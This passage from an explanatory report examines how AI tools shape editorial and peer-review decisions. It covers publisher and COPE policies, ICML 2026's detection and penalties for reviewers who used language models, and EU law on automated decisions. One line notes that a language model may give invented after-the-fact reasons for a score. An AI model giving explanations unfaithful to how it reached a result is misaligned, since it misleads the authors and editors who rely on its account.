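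Sorrentino and colleagues call this an internal migration of authority, because it happens within the newsroom without any policy permitting it. They argue that explanations can make it worse. If the model's recommendation includes an explanation that its framing "serves the public interest", the editor may feel that reading the explanation fulfils her duty, and may later cite it in her defence. They also describe an external migration, in which vendors and platforms gain influence over editorial work through the tools and infrastructure that newsrooms depend on.

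The review is better at describing how authority could shift than at showing how often it does. One team chose and interpreted the literature, and they acknowledge that another team might have organised it differently. Still, the three parts are useful for examining a particular office. At the psychology journal, the editor had the right to decide, but in practice the threshold determined his decision. He treated the score as knowledge, although nobody had told him that it was less reliable for papers like this one. He remained responsible because his name was on the letter.

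A publisher can match responsibility to control by giving editors enough time and information to form their own views, or by accepting more of the responsibility for decisions that its software largely determines. A small newspaper or journal may find both difficult. Sorrentino and colleagues report that smaller news organisations have fewer resources and less power to resist the terms that large technology companies set. Their editors may therefore have to answer for tools that they could not inspect or realistically refuse.

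## What do editorial policies and the law require?

An author who suspects that software led a journal to reject her paper can appeal to the journal's policies and, in Europe, to the law on personal data. The policies usually require that a person make the decision or that people disclose their use of AI. Very few require the journal to keep a record of what the software contributed.

### COPE's recommendations

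The closest thing to a shared rule on AI recommendations is still COPE's 2021 discussion document. COPE recommends that an editor take a direct part in accepting or rejecting any paper, because that decision "cannot be made by an AI tool alone". Retractions and reports to a researcher's institution shouldn't rely solely on AI either. Software may handle smaller matters by itself. For example, if it finds a recognisable face in a figure, it may ask the author for a missing consent form, but only an editor may reject the paper.

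COPE also wants publishers to explain how a tool computes its recommendations and to ensure suppliers are open about how they built and trained it. Authors have "the right to be informed" about which processes the journal automated and where AI decisions played a part. They can appeal against a decision based on an AI recommendation as they would any other, and the publisher is accountable for the decision.

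Under these recommendations, the sleep manuscript's author should learn that a tool scored her paper and roughly how it produced the score of 34. But COPE doesn't ask the journal to store the score, so the journal may no longer have this information when she appeals. COPE published the document to stimulate discussion, so it isn't formal policy.

In mid-2026, COPE introduced a set of Core Principles and a new Code of Conduct that its members must follow. The code has no separate provision on AI. Natalie Ridgway, COPE's executive officer, says in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that this was deliberate, because specific references would soon have been out of date and general principles such as transparency and accountability already cover AI. She also says that COPE is "not a regulator". General principles will stay current, but an author can't point to a rule that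 her journal broke by failing to log a score. Vicario has called for COPE to lead the work on shared standards, and wants editorial processes that make AI use "visible, reviewable and auditable", which would require a trace.

### Who must disclose what

In January 2026, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added a section on AI, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, to its recommendations for medical journals (ICMJE, 2026). Under this section, editors and publishers, as well as authors and reviewers, should disclose "which tool was used, and for what purpose". An editor could comply by writing "Triage model 3.2, to check scope", without recording the score, the reason for it or whether she agreed. The recommendation also doesn't specify whom she should tell.

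The rules on confidentiality are firmer. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells editors and reviewers not to upload a manuscript to a system that can't assure confidentiality unless the authors have explicitly agreed. It also asks journals to have a policy on AI in the review process and to tell authors about it.

The trade association STM concentrates on authors. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Classifying AI Use in Manuscript Preparation* (2025), it issued guidelines on AI in the publication process in 2023. It then classified the ways authors use AI. STM (2025) asks each publisher to decide which of these uses to allow and which ones authors must declare. NISO's *STM Releases Recommendations for Classification of AI Use in Manuscript Preparation* (2025) says the classification is meant to help publishers write their own policies rather than to set one for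 everybody. The classification doesn't cover the flags that software puts on manuscripts. STM's *AI in Science* promises that STM's own screening service will keep a person in the loop "to ensure editorial discretion and accountability".

Publishers' own rules differ most over what reviewers may do. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) explains that Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to improve the language and structure of a report they have written themselves, but they may not share the manuscript with it. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI) bans reviewers from using AI at all. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) worry that even a private system might carry ideas from an unpublished manuscript into the reviewer's later work. They admit that the journal can't verify which kind of model a reviewer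 uses.

PLOS has an unusually specific rule for editors. Its *Publication ethics for editorial board members* allows them to use AI for language editing, for translation, and to find reviewers with general search terms. They must disclose any use in the decision letter, and PLOS suggests including a statement that "no AI tool has been used for editorial evaluation of the submission content".

That assurance depends on what counts as AI. PLOS screens submissions with iThenticate, and COPE lists detecting overlapping text among the uses of AI in publishing. An author could therefore receive a letter saying that no AI evaluated her paper after software had compared it with millions of others. PLOS may reasonably see this as an office check rather than an editor's evaluation, but the author can't know which uses PLOS counted as AI evaluation. STM recommends that publishers start with an unambiguous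 definition of AI, which would help here. In *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*, Routledge (2026) announced changes to PLOS's AI policies in December 2026, so the wording for editors may also have changed.

Frontiers comes closest to asking for a trace. Its announcement, *Frontiers launches unique AI practical guidance for researchers, editors, and reviewers* (2026), offers templates for audit logs and advises people to make four checks before using AI for anything important: impact and oversight, policies, permitted inputs, and verification. *High-impact AI in editorial review and decision making* says editors should check every concern AI suggests against the manuscript and drop any they can't find there. But the log templates are optional, and the brief note that Frontiers asks for stays within the editorial office.

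Frontiers also offers reviewers and editors its own tool, which "should not dictate outcomes", according to the *AIRA Review Guide*. Frontiers asks editors to watch for reviewers who rely too heavily on AI, and the guide lists repetitive language and too many dashes among the warning signs. Many people write like that without AI, so an editor who acted on these signs would sometimes wrongly accuse a reviewer.

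The table sorts the rules by what they require of the people who use AI.

| | A human decision | Disclosure | A trace of what the AI contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPE, 2021 | An editor takes part in accepting or rejecting | Authors learn what the journal automated | An account of how the tool reached its result, but no stored record |
| ICMJE | People answer for the accuracy of AI output | Tool and purpose | None |
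| STM | Outside the classification's scope | Publishers choose what authors declare | None |
| PLOS | AI may not write the decision letter | Statement in the decision letter | None beyond that statement |
| Frontiers | AI may not decide | Whatever the journal's policy requires | A brief internal note |

The European Association of Science Editors' *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) strongly recommends that journals monitor whether people follow their AI policy and report on it regularly. A journal would have to keep some records to write these reports, and readers could learn from them whether the policy works. Because the reports would cover the journal as a whole, they wouldn't help an author find out what happened to her own paper.

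### ICML's two policies and 497 rejected papers

The 2026 ICML conference tested the effects of enforcing a rule on AI. It had two policies because researchers disagreed about what reviewers should be allowed to do with AI. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, write that some researchers saw language models as a chance to improve peer review and others saw them as a grave danger to academia.

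Under ICML's stricter Policy A, reviewers could use language models only incidentally, in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The more permissive Policy B let reviewers ask a model to explain a concept or find related work, but not to summarise the paper or suggest questions for the authors. Authors could require Policy A for their paper, but any of them who also reviewed then had to be willing to follow it. ICML held reviewers fully responsible for everything in their reviews under both policies.

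At ICML, only the organisers and the reviewer knew which policy the reviewer had to follow, so area chairs, who couldn't use generative AI in any form, didn't know which reviewers were allowed to use it. ICML told area chairs to treat suspicious reviews "at face value" and to give a review less weight only if it was poor, or if the authors had answered it well and the reviewers had failed to respond adequately. Severe evidence, such as invented citations, went to the organisers. These rules directed area chairs towards things they could check in the text but left them unable to trace a review to its source.

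In March 2026, ICML's organisers announced that 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A had used a language model in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. The organisers had hidden a marker in the submitted files that tended to leave a sign in text a model produced from them, and a person checked every flagged review. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), ICML deleted the flagged reviews, removed 51 reviewers who had used a model in more than half of their reviews, and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions.

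The rejected papers belonged to 398 "reciprocal reviewers", who review other people's papers in return for the conference considering their own. The other 108 flagged reviewers weren't reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so no paper was rejected because of them. The penalty therefore depended on the reviewer's reciprocal status as well as the offence. It also fell on co-authors who may not have reviewed anything. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that reviewers who broke the policy could lose every submission with their name on it, but co-authors couldn't look up which policy a reviewer was under.

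The flags were probably reliable. The organisers calculated a 0.0001 probability that chance would produce even one false flag among the Policy A reviews. This figure doesn't measure how many violations the method missed. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it may catch only the most careless cases, and in the conference's survey, many reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model.

A flag also couldn't show what the model had done. The organisers explicitly made no judgement about the quality of the reviews or the intentions of the people who submitted them. A reviewer who read the paper closely and then had a model rewrite her comments could get the same flag as one who had a model write the review without opening the paper. Both would break a complete ban, but Policy B allowed the rewriting and forbade only the second use. The method therefore can't enforce Policy B's most important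 rule, that the judgement must be the reviewer's own.

PREreview, a platform where researchers publish reviews of preprints, revised its policy in response to two kinds of behaviour, which Sansing (2026) describes in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*. Some reviewers seem to have used AI without declaring it, while others declared it properly but published several reviews in very quick succession. PREreview wants to make AI use clear "without being punitive", which may encourage the first group to be honest. The second group is harder to deal with, because these reviewers did disclose their AI use and readers still can't tell whether anyone read the preprints.

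### Are editorial tools high-risk under the AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act would give authors much more than these policies do if it treated editorial software as high-risk. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. People overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Article 86 also lets someone significantly harmed by a decision based on most kinds of listed high-risk system ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in that decision.

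None of this binds an ordinary triage tool, reviewer-matching program or homepage ranking. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and the courts, but neither scholarly publishing nor journalism is among them. The Act's second route to high-risk status, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, doesn't apply to editorial software either. The high-risk duties don't yet apply even to the systems on the list.

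Some related uses could qualify. A university that graded theses with a scoring tool would be evaluating learning outcomes, which is on the list. The list also includes monitoring and evaluating workers' performance, so a publisher that used AI to rate its employed editors from their triage logs might come under the Act even though the triage tool didn't. It includes allocating work based on people's past behaviour too, so an AI system that assigned stories to staff reporters that way might also qualify. It is less clear whether unpaid reviewers have the kind of work-related relationship that this entry covers.

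A publisher can still write the same duties into its contract with a vendor, even though the Act doesn't require it to.

### AI text that needs no label

One duty in the Act does affect newsrooms. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or manipulate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation "holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it.

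Suppose a newspaper has a language model draft an article about a hospital closure. If an editor reviews the draft and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it, the newspaper doesn't have to tell readers that AI wrote it. If the newspaper publishes AI-written reports of council meetings without human review, it has to label them as AI-written.

Lawmakers evidently accepted a responsible editor as a substitute for a label. But the article doesn't specify how closely the editor has to read the text, and people often accept wrong AI output even when they can check it. The article also doesn't require a record of the review. A newspaper that relies on the exception would be wise to note who reviewed each text and when, since it may have to prove the review happened.

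The duty applies to published text, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's suggestion about which story to pursue, or an AI review that only the editor and the author see. The case is less clear when a journal publishes its reviews beside the article, because it is debatable whether a review of a sleep study, for example, informs the public on a matter of public interest.

### When a score counts as a decision

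The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, could help an author more than the AI Act does. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when a person has given explicit consent, but that person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them. For decisions covered by Article 22, it adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

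In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it much harder for a journal to argue that Article 22 doesn't apply as long as an editor issues the decision. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor assessment of her. When she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score, it told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

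The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that the agency only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's final step counted, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank wouldn't have the information to give her one.

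The psychology journal could be in a similar position. If its tool scored 400 papers below 40 last year and the editors rejected 396 of them, that would look a lot like the banks' behaviour. If the editors had sent 120 of the 400 to reviewers, it would be much harder to argue that they drew strongly on the score. The Court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement can also mean that a good tool and careful editors reached the same conclusions independently. The journal's best evidence of this would be a first opinion that the editor saved before she saw the score.

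Unlike SCHUFA, which sold scores in its own right to many lenders, a triage vendor usually processes manuscripts on a publisher's instructions. The author would therefore probably have to bring her claim against the publisher.

### What the explanation would have to include

The Court ruled on the content of such an explanation in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that the customer couldn't afford it. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried it out, resisted, citing trade secrecy.

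The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and understandable. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which would be a counterfactual explanation like those for the sleep manuscript's score.

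The words "actually applied" arguably rule out reasons that a language model makes up after it has produced a score, however sensible they sound. If so, a publisher would need evidence that its explanations are faithful, which would be hard to find for many language models.

If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information in question to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court could therefore overrule a triage vendor's refusal to discuss its model.

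### Is a rejected manuscript important enough?

These rights depend on whether a rejection affects the author "similarly significantly" to a legal effect. No court appears to have ruled on whether rejecting a manuscript does.

The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions that qualify: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement. Guidelines from European data protection authorities add effects to look for, such as a lasting impact on someone's circumstances or the loss of a job opportunity. A single desk rejection seems less serious than either of the preamble's examples, since the author loses a few weeks and perhaps some prestige but can send the paper to another journal the next day.

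For some authors a rejection does have such effects. A doctoral student may need one more publication to graduate, and a researcher on a temporary contract may miss a permanent post because a paper came out too late. If 200 journals use the same tool, an author whose vocabulary it misjudges could be rejected repeatedly, even if she submits elsewhere. A court might reasonably find that the same kind of decision is significant for one author and not for another. That would be awkward for journals, which rarely know how much a rejection would affect an author.

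A manuscript's score and an editor's notes on it are probably the author's personal data, even though they assess a text rather than a person. The argument is by analogy with the Court's 2017 judgment in *Nowak* (case C-434/16), which held that a candidate's written answers in a professional exam, and the examiner's comments on them, are the candidate's personal data. The author could then ask for a copy of the score and notes under Article 15 even if Article 22 didn't apply, but she might have no right to an explanation of the score. The journal could also withhold details that identify a reviewer.

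National law can remove some of these protections. Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and lets them exempt work done for journalism or academic expression where necessary. Countries have used this power differently. A newspaper can often rely on such an exemption, but a journal would have to argue that rejecting a paper is itself a form of academic expression, and whether that argument succeeds might depend on where the journal is based.
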